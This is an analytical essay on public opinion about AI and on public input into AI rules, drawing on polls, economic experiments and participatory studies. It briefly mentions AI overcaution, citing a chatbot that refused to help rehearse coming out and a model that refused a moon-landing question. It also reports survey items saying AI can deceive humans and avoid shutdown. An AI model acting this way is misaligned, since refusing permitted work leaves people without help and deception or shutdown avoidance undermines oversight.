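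Support for a ban depends heavily on the alternative offered, but this doesn't necessarily mean people's opinions are weak. Support for the AI Policy Institute's ban fell from 63% to 21% when the alternative was guardrails instead of no regulation. Someone who ranks guardrails first, a ban second and no regulation last would give those answers, and the majorities in all three questions fit that ranking. Similarly, 57% preferred banning a local data centre to allowing one without AI rules, but only 38% preferred a ban when the data centre came with guardrails. People seem to prefer regulated AI fairly consistently, and to support a ban mostly as a fallback.

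The Future of Life Institute's survey has clearer signs of people agreeing too easily. Respondents could support as many approaches to advanced AI as they liked. Slow, heavily regulated development was supported by 73% and an immediate pause by 64%, which are compatible if the slow development comes after the pause. But among people working in AI or machine learning, 52% supported unrestricted development and an even larger share supported heavy regulation, so some must have supported both.

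Knowing more about AI or using it often doesn't seem to stop people worrying about it, though regular users are less keen on slowing it down. The institute gave respondents a 16-question quiz on what AI can already do, and 77% of the top scorers thought uncontrollability was a good reason not to build superhuman AI, compared with 52% of the lowest scorers. However, respondents were marked correct for saying that AI can already deceive humans and act to avoid being shut down, which gave people who already feared AI an advantage on those questions. People who described themselves as experts, or who used AI every day, were more open to unrestricted development. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) found that 48% of daily users were worried about AI, almost the same as the 50% of all Americans.

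Majorities also support regulation when the question includes a mild counterargument. The AI Policy Institute told people that a formal safety review could create red tape, slow innovation and give officials too much control, and 65% still supported it. Rutgers asked people to choose between strict regulation because of AI's risks and minimal regulation to promote innovation, and 59% chose strict regulation while 25% chose minimal regulation.

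Support is lower when questions raise competition with other countries. When the AI Policy Institute asked about working with other countries on shared safety standards, and warned that China might carry on without restrictions, 55% were supportive and 26% opposed. Fox News (2026) asked 1,002 registered voters whether the United States should coordinate with other countries on AI regulation or act independently, and 51% chose coordination. About six in ten Democrats chose coordination, while a similar share of Republicans preferred to act independently.

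These answers don't show whether people would still slow American AI if China refused to slow down, the objection President Trump has raised. Slightly under half of AP-NORC's respondents thought competing with China was highly important. Stephanie Stewart, a teacher in Utah who took part in the poll, didn't see why the United States had to do something just because China was doing it. But in the AI Policy Institute's survey, 71% thought keeping AI from America's enemies and preserving the country's advantage mattered more than giving developers freedom to innovate. Many people may want a slowdown only if other countries slow down too.

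Answers to questions that pollsters repeat over time have shifted slowly, mostly towards caution. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 50% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in June 2025 and 52% a year later, a change too small to mean anything. In polls by Quinnipiac University (2026), the share saying the government isn't doing enough to regulate AI rose from 69% in April 2025 to 74% in March 2026. Gallup (2026) found that attitudes improved for two years, then cooled in 2026, especially among young adults.

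That shift among the young may help explain why two polls had conflicting results. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 41% of voters under 35 were more concerned than excited, compared with 73% of those aged 65 and over. But in the AP-NORC poll three months later, people under 30 were more concerned about the pace of AI than people aged 60 and over. The questions were different, though, and the institute's opt-in sample may have included unusually enthusiastic young people.

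Comparisons over longer periods are less reliable. In Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe's 2018 survey, 31% of Americans supported developing high-level machine intelligence, an idea close to expert-level AI. GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence* reports that 27% were opposed, 29% were neutral and 12% didn't know. In 2025, 57% of the Future of Life Institute's respondents wanted a conditional or permanent ban on expert-level AI. Opposition may well have grown, but the 2018 survey didn't offer the option of waiting until the technology was safe, which some supporters of development might have chosen.

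Support for a pause has probably changed less. In April 2023, shortly after the open letter, YouGov found 58% to 61% in favour, depending on the wording. Rethink Priorities (2023) used a more neutral description, saying that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter and others disagreed, and estimated support at 51% and opposition at 25%. In 2025, the Future of Life Institute found 64% support, only slightly above YouGov's figures, for a pause until AI was proven safe. Rethink Priorities also estimated that 72% of Americans worried little or not at all about AI in their daily lives, and warned that some answers on such an unfamiliar topic might not reflect real opinions.

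Stable totals don't prove that individuals have stable opinions. If a fifth of the population changed their minds about a ban each month, the total would stay the same as long as equal numbers moved in each direction. Pew and NORC both survey the same panels repeatedly, so either could ask panel members about superintelligence twice and see how many give the same answer.

The evidence that people generally want control and caution is strong, because it appears in polls by different organisations and with different wording. The evidence that they want a ban is much weaker. Support for a ban depends on which other options are offered, and no pollster has told people what they might personally lose under one. The Future of Life Institute's poll came closest. In it, 83% of respondents thought curing diseases was a good reason to develop expert-level AI, and a majority still wanted to wait until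 it was safe or never build it. But they didn't have to say how long they would wait. A respondent might accept a one-year delay to a drug for her father in return for better safety testing, but refuse a ten-year delay.

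## When wishes for oneself and wishes for society conflict

An office manager can want AI to free up her evenings and also want nobody to lose a job to it. These wishes may seem contradictory for two possible reasons.

A respondent may want several compatible things, such as free evenings and a cure for her father, and mention a different one in answer to each question.

The other possibility is that giving everyone what they want for themselves destroys something they all want. If AI lets every office manager in a firm do more work, the firm may start expecting more from them all, and none of them gets home earlier. A developer can deal with the first problem by asking better questions, but the second would remain even if an AI served each user perfectly. This is one reason to ask whether an AI should follow its user's values or aim at good outcomes for everyone.

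### Two studies, two answers

In Anthropic's interviews, 9.4% of Claude users wished mainly for changes to society, while 48% of Americans in its national survey chose curing disease. The words "for you" in the interviews may explain some of this gap, but the studies differed in at least four ways.

| | Interviews | National survey |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | What AI would do "for you" | Hopes for AI |
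| Format | Open questions in a chat | A list of 17 hopes |
| Sample | 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries | 51,993 Americans, weighted to match the population |
| Wishes counted per person | One, picked out by Claude | Three, picked by the respondent |

Any of these could explain much of the gap. With three choices, the office manager can use one on an easier life and still have one left for curing disease. If everyone who chose curing disease had ranked it second or third, no one would have picked it when limited to one choice. That is very unlikely, but it means the number of choices could in principle account for the entire gap. The list also reminded people of cancer and Alzheimer's, and people who use Claude for their jobs may think of work first.

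A randomised experiment could separate these effects. Researchers would give each of 2,000 people from the general population one of eight versions of the question, covering every combination of wording, format and number of choices. About 1,000 people would see "for you" and 1,000 would not, with the other two features balanced between the groups. Any difference larger than chance would then come from the wording. The margin of error would be at most about 4 percentage points, far smaller than the 39-point gap. Repeating the experiment with Claude users would show how much the sample matters.

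With eight versions, the researchers could also check whether the wording matters more in an open question than in one with a list of answers. They could then ask everyone the same question with the other wording, to see how many people hold both kinds of wish.

At least one interviewee raised a concern for other people that was separate from their wish for themselves. In *Interview with Claude* (2025), a transcript that a visual effects artist put online, the artist's magic-wand wish was for an assistant that would keep their calendar, buy their groceries and help them cope with ADHD. When the interviewer asked at the end if they wanted to add anything about the role of chatbots in their life or society, the artist asked whether Anthropic's staff gave any thought to "the single mother working the basic data entry 9-5". Labelling the interview only by the artist's main wish would probably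 miss this concern.

### A cure for one child

Even a single wish can be hard to classify, as with the Polish software engineer who wanted a cure for their daughter. The engineer hoped she would have "equal chances in the world" and said this mattered most to them. Claude classified the wish as societal transformation, which Anthropic defined as using AI for broad human flourishing rather than personal gain. The engineer's motive was deeply personal, but a cure would also help other children with the same disorder.

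People in this category often talked about health care, wanting AI to detect cancer earlier or speed up the search for drugs. Many had lost relatives, lived with a chronic illness or watched someone they loved wait for the right diagnosis.

Fulfilling people's wishes about their own work can also benefit others. As an example of professional excellence, Anthropic quotes an American health worker who received 100 to 150 messages a day from doctors and nurses. After AI took over some of the paperwork, the worker had more patience with nurses and more time to explain things to patients' families.

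If the aim is to decide what AI should work on, it makes sense to classify wishes by whom they would help, because a cure helps the same people whatever the reason for wanting it. The motive matters when resources are limited. If researchers could use AI on only one disease this year, the parent would presumably choose the daughter's disorder, even if another disease killed far more children.

### When everyone competes

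Suppose ten office managers at one firm compete for bonuses, and each can use AI to take on extra work. Checking the AI's output takes up part of their evenings, and each manager values that lost time at $20 a week. Getting ahead of the other nine is worth $35 a week, and falling behind them costs $40. If all ten do the same thing, nobody gets ahead or falls behind. The table shows one manager's weekly gain or loss.

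| | The other nine don't use AI | The other nine use AI |
|---|---|---|
| She doesn't use AI | $0 | −$40 |
| She uses AI | +$15 | −$20 |

She is $15 better off using AI if the others don't use it, and $20 better off if they do. The same is true for each of them, so all ten use it, and each ends up $20 a week worse off than if nobody had. All ten would vote for a rule against taking on extra work with AI, but none would gain by giving it up alone. If a pollster asked her whether she wants to use AI and whether she wants the firm to restrict it, she could honestly answer yes to both.

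The rule helps only because the managers gain nothing from AI except an advantage over one another. If AI also saved each user $30 worth of effort a week, everyone would be $10 better off when all ten used it, and the rule would do harm. Customers might also benefit from the extra work. So to find out whether people are in a trap, researchers need to know how much they value a product when others have it, and whether they would prefer that nobody had it.

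Economists have measured both personal and collective wishes about social media. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) describe an experiment with more than 1,000 American college students. They first measured how much each student would have to be paid to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while everyone else kept using it. They then asked the same question, but supposing the other participants at the student's college would give it up too. Finally, they asked whether students would pay, or would need to be paid, to have the platform switched off for all participants at their college, including themselves. The choices involved real money, and the researchers promised to carry out the shutdown at any college where they could recruit two-thirds of the students.

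The policy brief *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) gives the final figures. TikTok users valued four weeks of access at $55 on average, or $39 if fewer students on campus were using it. But they would pay an average of $24 to have it switched off for everyone, and the average was $43 when students who didn't use TikTok were included. Asked why they stayed on a platform they wished didn't exist, users most often cited fear of missing out.

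To check whether the students just disliked technology companies, or seeing their friends on their phones, the researchers repeated the experiment with map apps, which people can give up without losing touch with their friends. Students wanted to keep the map apps. Not all social media users were trapped, however. In the 2023 draft, 64% of TikTok users and 48% of Instagram users would have been better off without the platform, so about half of Instagram's users were happy that it existed.

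### Parents and AI for schoolwork

Some of the same economists have found signs of a similar trap with AI. In *Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents' educational decisions*, Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2026) asked parents of teenagers how much they would pay for three months of Claude Pro, worth $60, for their child's schoolwork. Parents named a price for each of four situations, in which 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of teenagers in their state used AI. If a parent's price was higher than a randomly drawn sum, the parent got the subscription. Otherwise the parent got the money, which gave parents a reason to answer honestly.

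The more other teenagers used AI, the more parents were willing to pay. The average amount they would pay rose by $1.83 for every 10-percentage-point increase in the share of other teenagers using AI, and was more than 60% higher at the highest level of use than at the lowest.

Roughly half the parents in the main experiment were also told about a study of high school students who had used AI without restrictions. Those students' quantitative reasoning scores fell by nearly 20% when they took a test without AI. Parents who heard this went from thinking that AI improves such skills to thinking that it damages them, but they would pay almost exactly as much for the subscription as before. However, 57% of them would have preferred that no student could use AI, compared with 44% of the other parents.

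This is what we would expect from the office managers' example. A parent who learns that AI is bad for all children still has a reason to buy it for their own child, because the other children have it. Follow-up experiments counted against another explanation, that parents took AI's popularity as a sign that it works well. Telling parents that more teenagers used AI did not change how good they thought it was or how many wanted a ban.

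The evidence is weaker than in the social media experiment because parents had money at stake when they priced the subscription, but not when they said they wanted a ban. The two results could also come partly from different parents, some who would pay a lot and others who wanted the ban. The researchers asked parents who wanted a ban why they let their own teenager use AI. Most gave reasons other than children falling behind, but that was still the most common reason, mentioned by about 20%. The researchers consider this a minimum because people don't write down every motive. The best support for a trap comes from a small follow-up with 200 parents, described in an earlier working paper, *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption* (Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues, 2025). Most of those parents would not let their child use AI if other children didn't.

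Parents may be able to escape this trap. A much stronger warning about the risks reduced what they would pay, although they would still pay more when more teenagers used AI. The type of product also mattered. In another experiment, 56% of parents wanted to ban apps that solve maths problems for students, but only 39% wanted to ban an AI tutor that guides students towards the answer. Many parents seem to want a good tutor for their own child and not to mind if other children have one too.

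### Cars that sacrifice their passengers

With self-driving cars, people also want one thing for themselves and another for everyone, but they don't welcome a common rule. In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) used six online surveys to ask Americans to imagine a car that must either hit pedestrians or swerve and kill its own passenger. In the first survey, 76% of 182 people thought it more moral to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In the second, only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save a single pedestrian.

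People were much less keen to ride in such a car. In one survey, 259 people imagined travelling with someone else, such as a relative, and rated from 1 to 100 how likely they would be to buy each type of car. The median answer was 50 for a car that always protected its passengers and 19 for one that minimised deaths. In another survey, people divided 100 points among several ways of programming a car. The program that sacrificed passengers received a median of 50 points for morality and 50 for use in other people's cars, but 33 as something to buy.

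This differs from the TikTok trap because most people did not welcome a law that applied to everyone. Average support for legally requiring the sacrifice stayed below the middle of a 100-point scale, even when it would save ten people. In the last survey, the median likelihood of buying a car was 59 without such regulation and 21 with it. Bonnefon and colleagues therefore warn that a law meant to save lives could increase deaths overall, by putting people off a technology that would prevent many ordinary crashes.

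Opposing the law looks odd from a purely selfish point of view. If a crash involves one passenger and ten pedestrians, and someone is equally likely to be any of the eleven, their chance of dying is 10 in 11 when the car protects its passenger and 1 in 11 when it doesn't. But people probably picture themselves in the car, perhaps with their child, and someone who drives everywhere and rarely walks might be safer without the law. Others may accept the sacrifice as moral but not want the government to require it. So some people oppose a law that would make them safer, while others face a real conflict between their moral views and what they want for their family.

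The surveys are also old and hypothetical. Hardly anyone had ridden in a driverless car in 2015, and even the car that protected its passengers didn't appeal to many people. *What might matter in autonomous cars adoption* (2018) cautions against drawing early conclusions from such research, because people's answers may not reflect what happens in practice. Bonnefon and colleagues themselves thought opinion could change.

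### Worrying about oneself and about society

In October 2025 the website Clearer Thinking asked 403 Americans how concerned they were about AI's effects on their own lives and on society. The same people answered both questions in the same format, so the comparison avoids most of the problems with Anthropic's two studies. Travis M.'s *Study Report* found that 35% were highly concerned about their own lives and 55% about society. About 43% were more concerned about society than about themselves, 2.4% were more concerned about themselves, and the rest were equally concerned about both.

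These people don't necessarily care more about society than about themselves. Someone who expects AI to eliminate one job in ten could reasonably feel fairly safe at work and still dread living in a country with millions unemployed. People may also think that others are easier to fool than they are. Respondents worried most about AI-generated misinformation, and few people expect to fall for a fake video themselves.

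Anthropic's national survey shows a similar pattern. In it, 56% of respondents worried about becoming unable to think without AI. Only about a fifth of them said that losing AI tomorrow would significantly disrupt their lives, compared with about a third of those who weren't worried. Some worried respondents may have been thinking of their children or colleagues, and educators were among the most worried occupational groups. But people who fear becoming dependent on AI may also use it less for that reason.

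Wishes don't always follow the same pattern as worries. For example, leogao found that many more people would choose to live forever than would make longer life a priority for humanity.

### Do people mean their wishes for society?

On a cynical reading, people sincerely want what they ask for themselves and mention society only to look good. People do distort their answers. *The Social Desirability Atlas* (Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues, 2025) collects studies that compared what people told researchers with records of what they had done. In a study of Ugandan businesses, 85% of tax evaders denied evading tax, while people in such studies who had done nothing wrong rarely said they had. Some people falsely claimed admirable behaviour such as voting, but few who had done it denied it.

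People do this because they fear punishment, want others to think well of them, or want to think well of themselves. An anonymous survey can't remove the last motive, so the office manager may still tick "curing diseases" partly because she would feel selfish if she didn't.

Surveys probably overstate wishes for society somewhat, but nobody knows by how much, because researchers can't check what people really hope for against a record, as they can with voting. The usual remedies are also unreliable. In a list experiment, for example, people report only how many statements on a list apply to them, not which ones. Bursztyn and colleagues found that this method sometimes confuses people or makes a topic seem more sensitive than it is.

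The same bias affects wishes for oneself, so they aren't automatically more honest than wishes for society. Wanting more time with one's children sounds at least as good as wanting to cure cancer, and wanting to be richer than one's neighbours sounds worse than either. Someone who wants AI to make them rich, or to be their girlfriend, has a good reason to say they want more time with their children instead.

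People also sometimes use their own money to back their views about what others should do. The students did so when they offered to pay for a campus without TikTok. In the experiment behind *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026), people gave up money to punish others for using language models, and they punished heavier use more severely. Neither result shows that people are unselfish. The students would have escaped their own fear of missing out, and the punishers may have resented someone else's unfair advantage. But the cynic overlooks that a wish about how everyone should behave can be sincere and still partly selfish.

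Self-interest doesn't seem to explain most opinions about AI, since people with different amounts to gain or lose from it mostly don't disagree sharply. In the Clearer Thinking study, neither income nor social class predicted how worried people were, and 12 personal traits together explained only 8% of the variation. In Anthropic's national survey, the heaviest AI users were about as likely as everyone else to want the government involved, and they had nearly identical views on what it should regulate.

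Self-interest is easier to see when people think about jobs. In the same survey, Americans with postgraduate degrees were almost 10 points more likely to worry about job loss than those with no more than a high school education, and Anthropic points out that the postgraduates' work overlaps more with what AI does. However, 54% of people who used AI every day at work were worried about job loss, compared with 70% of people who didn't use AI at all. Perhaps daily users feel more secure because they have learned to work with it. Education and AI use are crude measures of self-interest, since a daily user could be a programmer whose income is rising or a translator who is about to lose her clients.

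Self-interest probably has more influence when people can picture a specific loss to themselves or their family. In the self-driving car surveys, people approved less of the sacrifice when they imagined a relative in the car, although on average they still considered it moral. They were far less willing to buy the car. Few questions about what AI should do for society involve such a loss, so people can answer them sincerely without knowing what they would give up. Researchers could find out by offering respondents a choice between a free AI subscription and a donation of the same value to medical research, and then giving some of them what they chose.

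## What people ask for when they write rules for an AI

When people write instructions for a chatbot, they focus on how it should behave and rarely mention their wishes for cures, money or free time. Most often they ask it to tell the truth, while fewer ask it to be kind, useful or safe.

### 1,500 sets of instructions

The largest collection of such instructions is in PRISM, a dataset released in 2024. It covers 1,500 people from 75 countries, all English speakers who do small paid tasks online. The US and UK samples matched the census, but few participants came from the Global South.

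In one question, people were asked to imagine instructing an AI language model how to behave, and to treat their answer as core principles for every task. They were asked which "characteristics, personality traits or features" the AI should have, and could also name behaviour they didn't want and say how the AI should adapt to different settings, such as professional help or storytelling. Answers were meant to be two to five sentences long, and averaged 40 words.

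Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, sorted the answers by the values they expressed. They started from ValueCompass, a list of human values based on a psychological theory used to compare cultures. They added two categories that came up often, seeming human and seeking a relationship with the user, and changed three others. They redefined "social order", for example, as guardrails, meaning restrictions on what a chatbot will say or do. For each value, they recorded whether an answer asked for it, opposed it or was unclear.

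This sorting involved a lot of judgement. One person coded all the answers, a second independently coded a tenth of them, and a language model coded the full set. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 0 means the coders agreed no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means they always agreed. Kappa was 0.49 between the two people and 0.55 between the model and the first coder on the same answers. If two coders each found a value in half the answers, they would agree half the time by chance, and a kappa of 0.49 would mean they agreed about 75% of the time.

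| What people asked for | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 49% |
| Helpfulness, friendship or love | 23% |
| Usefulness | 22% |
| Politeness | 22% |
| Protection from danger | 21% |
| Answers that are easy to understand | 19% |
| Careful thought, including admitting uncertainty | 18% |
| Adapting to the user or the setting | 12% |
| Fairness and equality | 12% |
| A range of viewpoints | 10% |

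The coders disagreed so much that the order of the four values between 21% and 23% means very little. Truthfulness's lead is much more reliable, because more than twice as many people asked for it as for anything else. The most common prohibition, given by 18% of respondents, was against influencing users, a category that included bias.

### Why nobody asked for wealth

Ten values on the list, including wealth and meaning in life, got no requests. Many of the Claude users Anthropic interviewed did want AI to make them richer, but PRISM asked what an AI should be like, and wealth makes little sense as a trait for a chatbot. Someone who hopes to get rich with AI might tell it to be accurate about investments, which would count as a request for truthfulness.

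Health shows the same effect. Only four of the 1,500 respondents asked for anything in the health category, although curing disease was the top hope in Anthropic's national survey. The office manager might tell a chatbot to admit when it isn't sure about her father's medicines, but she would have little reason to mention a cure, however much she wants one.

Respondents also rarely asked for limits on AI. About 5% asked for obedience, five people mentioned Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, and one mentioned Skynet, the hostile AI in *Terminator*. Human control is far more popular when pollsters ask about it directly, but PRISM's respondents were picturing a chatbot, and few people worry that a chatbot will take over.

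People also wrote whatever came to mind. The median respondent finished the survey of about 20 questions in 13 minutes, and many probably left out things that chatbots already did well. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale were surprised that so many people asked for politeness, since most chatbots are already polite.

Answers about how an AI should behave may be more useful to a company writing rules for one than wishes for cures. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that benefiting humanity is the company's own goal, and that it wants its models to follow instructions within set rules rather than pursue that goal autonomously.

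### What people mean by "truthful"

Most people who wanted truthfulness just used words like "factual" or "accurate". Those who went into more detail had different ideas about how a chatbot should find the truth. Some wanted it to gather information from all sides and let them make up their own minds. Others wanted it to rely on reputable sources or the consensus of experts, and a smaller group mentioned science, peer review or fact-checking. Some people also wanted to hear the truth even if it was unpopular, or told the AI to reject political correctness.

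Suppose the office manager asks about a supplement that most doctors consider useless for her father's disease. A chatbot that follows expert consensus would advise her against it. One that presents all sides would also describe the views of people who believe it works, and she might conclude that the question is open.

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale argue that a single reward model is unlikely to capture all these ideas of truth. A reward model is a program that learns which responses people prefer from comparisons they make, and developers use its scores to train a chatbot. The argument is convincing for contested questions, but for many others the different ideas of truth lead to the same answer. For example, everyone who asks about the maximum dose of a medicine wants the right number. Since most respondents didn't explain what they meant, it is hard to know how many would really disagree.

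People may also fail to recognise the truth. PRISM's participants later chatted with AI models and chose between their responses, and the researchers checked a random sample of 50 conversations. Twelve responses contained factual claims, and nine of those responses had at least one error. In two cases the user picked the response with the most mistakes. Another user asked about the safety of COVID vaccines and dismissed the correct answers as propaganda.

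Twelve responses are far too few to estimate an error rate, and the chatbots are now more than two years old. But the two bad choices show how training on comparisons can go wrong. If people can't spot a mistake, they may reward a chatbot for making it, even if they want the truth.

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also suggest that because well-funded models keep making things up, companies' methods must be failing to identify what people want. A simpler explanation is that companies know people want accurate answers but find it hard to build models that always give them.

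### Warmth and guardrails

About 15% of respondents discussed whether a chatbot should seem human. Of these, 57% wanted it to, 33% didn't and 10% had mixed feelings. Some only wanted it to sound less like a robot, but others wanted emotional support, and one asked it to "create the illusion that it can empathize". Among those opposed, some wanted it to keep its distance, some worried that it would replace human relationships, and others found the idea "very creepy".

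Guardrails came up in 11% of answers. Of those answers, 65% favoured them, 23% opposed them and 11% were mixed. Supporters wanted to protect users and the people they might harm. Opponents complained of censorship and watered-down answers. Some people with mixed feelings had run into restrictions themselves. One user's chatbot, for example, refused to help them rehearse coming out to a transphobic parent.

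Respondents often wrote rules with exceptions, such as "should never sound human, unless otherwise asked". Asking people to compare two responses doesn't capture such exceptions. A company could settle much of the disagreement about how warm an AI should be by letting users choose, because one user's choice does little harm to others. Guardrails are harder to leave to users, since someone who turns them off to get help with a weapon puts other people in danger.

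Men were about 13 percentage points less likely to ask for helpfulness, friendship or love, and people with graduate degrees were about 11 points more likely to ask for truthfulness. The researchers tested many traits and made no predictions in advance, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

### Training a model on the public's rules

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project trained a language model on rules that members of the public had written. Anthropic was already training its models on a constitution, a written set of principles, using a method called Constitutional AI. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) describe the model in *Collective Constitutional AI* and believe it was the first to be trained on principles from the public.

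The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults who resembled the population in age, gender, income and region. Participants had to have read news about generative AI in the past four months and discussed it with friends or family in the past month. Pilot studies without this filter had attracted more spam. The researchers assumed the filter wouldn't bias the sample much, because 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT. But discussing AI with friends or family takes much more interest than having heard of ChatGPT, so the participants were probably more interested in AI than most Americans.

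Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and add their own. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's constitution. Participants could agree, disagree or pass, and had to vote on at least 30 statements before writing one. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

The researchers removed duplicates and statements they considered nonsensical, hateful, irrelevant or too badly written to understand, which left 275 statements. For example, they ruled out a statement that the AI should report illegal activity, because the model had no way of doing so. AI agents can now send emails and fill in online forms, so a company running the exercise today would have to take that statement seriously.

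To choose among the 275 statements, the researchers used Polis's standard method to divide participants into two groups with similar voting patterns. They then gave each statement a score for consensus across the groups:

score = (estimated share of group A who agree) × (estimated share of group B who agree)

If 90% of one group and 80% of the other agreed with a statement, it would score 0.72. If 98% of one group but only half of the other agreed, it would score 0.49. The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 separate ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's constitution. The cut-off was 0.723, so both of these statements would have missed it, the first only narrowly.

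This protects the smaller group from being outvoted, but it also excludes anything that one group dislikes. A strong rule for or against guardrails would probably have failed for this reason, and the constitution would then not cover a question on which people most need a decision.

Finally, the researchers merged similar statements and reworded them for training. "AI should be respectful", for example, became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

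Huang and colleagues found it encouraging that the participants disagreed so little. This may partly be because few people would vote against an AI being respectful. Disagreements are more likely when two good principles conflict, and the researchers left the model to deal with such conflicts. For example, the public's constitution included principles about being as truthful as possible and promoting good mental health. If the office manager asked how long her father had to live, the model might have to choose between those two principles.

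### How the two models compared

About half the ideas in the public's constitution and Anthropic's overlapped. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on making AI accessible to people with disabilities. It also more often described good behaviour to encourage, while Anthropic's concentrated on bad behaviour to avoid.

The researchers trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. The public's model scored 72.3% on a broad test of knowledge and 85.6% on school maths problems, compared with 72.4% and 85.2% for the other model. The public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories tested, including disability. People who chatted with both models found no clear difference in helpfulness.

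The raters also compared how harmful the models were. The scores differed by 22 Elo points, a small gap that corresponds to winning about 53% of comparisons. The difference was only just statistically significant, and it is unclear which model did better, because the score is labeled "harmlessness" in the paper's text and "harmfulness" in its table.

The two models answered some questions differently. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained why scientists think it was real, and the other model refused to answer. This fits the public's emphasis on objectivity, although the researchers had picked questions they expected the models to answer differently.

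The experiment is good evidence that a company can train a model on the public's rules without making it less capable, but weaker evidence that the model behaved as the public wanted. The researchers could not directly measure how well either model followed its constitution, and they hired separate raters to compare the models rather than asking the people who wrote the rules.

### OpenAI's study of its own rules

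OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that sets out how the company's models should behave. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people judged example responses without having to read the document. They lived in 19 countries, and about a third of the participants were in the United States. They had to be able to read English but could explain their views in their own language.

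Each participant looked at 5 to 20 requests to a chatbot. For each request, they ranked four possible responses and explained their ranking. AI models had written the responses to reflect a range of opinions. Participants also rated criteria for a good response on a scale from −10 to 10, and could add their own.

To compare these rankings with the Model Spec, OpenAI had its GPT-5 Thinking model rank the same responses according to the document. The model's rankings matched the participants' about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness, objectivity and expressing uncertainty, but lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

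The 80% figure suggests that most participants would accept most of the Model Spec, but it also partly reflects the model that ranked the responses. As OpenAI acknowledges, that model had already learned from data on human preferences, so it might have predicted people's choices fairly well without the document. OpenAI could test this by having the same model rank the responses without seeing the Model Spec.

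The company then tried two ways of finding changes that would bring the document closer to participants' views. In one, an AI model analyzed the disagreements, proposed new wording and tested whether it improved agreement. In the other, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and an AI model checked whether participants' explanations supported them. The researcher noticed some things the automated approach missed, including that participants would want a chatbot to recognize indirect signs of suicidal intent.

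### What OpenAI changed and what it declined

One adopted change, quoted in OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), concerned political persuasion. The old version allowed "general persuasive political content" unless it exploited the characteristics of a person or group to manipulate them. The new version allows political content for "an unspecified or broad audience", with the same exception, and adds that the topic or politician makes no difference. A user can ask for a speech praising a particular mayor, for example, as long as it addresses voters in general. This is mostly a clarification, because the old wording could already have covered such a speech.

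OpenAI did not adopt two more significant requests. Many participants wanted chatbots to write political content tailored to particular audiences, but the company refused because of the risk of individualised persuasion on a huge scale. A large share also wanted OpenAI to allow erotica for consenting adults, which it agreed to in principle but postponed until it had done more research and built suitable safeguards. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) points out that participants may not have fully considered such risks during a brief ranking exercise.

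That is a fair defence of OpenAI's decision on political content. A participant who judges one persuasive letter may see nothing wrong with it, because the danger comes from a campaign that sends a different letter to each of ten million voters. But in both cases the public wanted looser rules and OpenAI kept the stricter ones, so the study did little to test whether it would accept a public preference it disagreed with.

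### Public input in companies' rules since then

Anthropic has used at least one idea from its Collective Constitutional AI experiment. In March 2024, it reported in the model card for its Claude 3 models that it had added a principle from that research about respect for disability rights.

OpenAI had already been running pilot studies with around 1,000 people before the 2025 study, according to its *Sharing the latest Model Spec*. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that many changes to the Model Spec had come from public feedback, which includes feedback forms, published criticism and organised efforts to gather democratic input. These sources are very different, and a company can act on one expert's well-argued complaint without knowing whether anyone else agrees.

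OpenAI has also used the 2025 answers to measure its models. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) collects the criteria that participants rated or wrote, leaving out unclear and irrelevant ones. The full version has about 15,000 criteria for 986 requests, and a short version has up to four popular and compatible criteria for each request.

Making the criteria compatible removed some real disagreements. For a request about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one of the participants' criteria was that the chatbot should avoid religious commentary unless asked, and another was that it should explain the Islamic context. The short version includes neither criterion.

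To test the criteria, Hitzig and colleagues asked 982 people, including 297 who were new to the project, to rank new responses. The response that scored higher on the criteria won slightly over 60% of individual comparisons. But the scores matched the group's average ranking about 75% of the time, so they predicted group preferences better than individual ones. The researchers warn that a higher-scoring response isn't always better, because the criteria reflect the biases of the people who wrote them and may conflict with safety.

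### What the public didn't decide

| Exercise | Who chose the topics | Who filtered the answers | Who made the final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, as analysed by Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale | Respondents, in answer to a question about behaviour | Academic researchers, who sorted answers into values | Nobody, since the analysis didn't set any rules |
| Huang and colleagues | Participants, with 21 statements to start them off | Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project | The same researchers, for an experimental model |
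| OpenAI, 2025 | OpenAI, which based the requests on its Model Spec | OpenAI's researchers and AI models | OpenAI's internal reviewers |

The choice of topics may matter more than the final decision, because people can't object to a rule they never see. OpenAI built its requests around parts of the Model Spec it considered subjective, such as fairness, empathy, erotica and political manipulation. Participants who wanted the company to build its models more slowly had no obvious way to say so. Polis gave people more freedom, but the researchers still asked only for rules for a chatbot they had already decided to build.

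Some filtering is unavoidable because people submit nonsense and duplicates. Outsiders can check some of this filtering because both companies' research teams released data from the public. For example, anyone can apply a different cut-off to the Polis votes and see which statements would have been included in the constitution.

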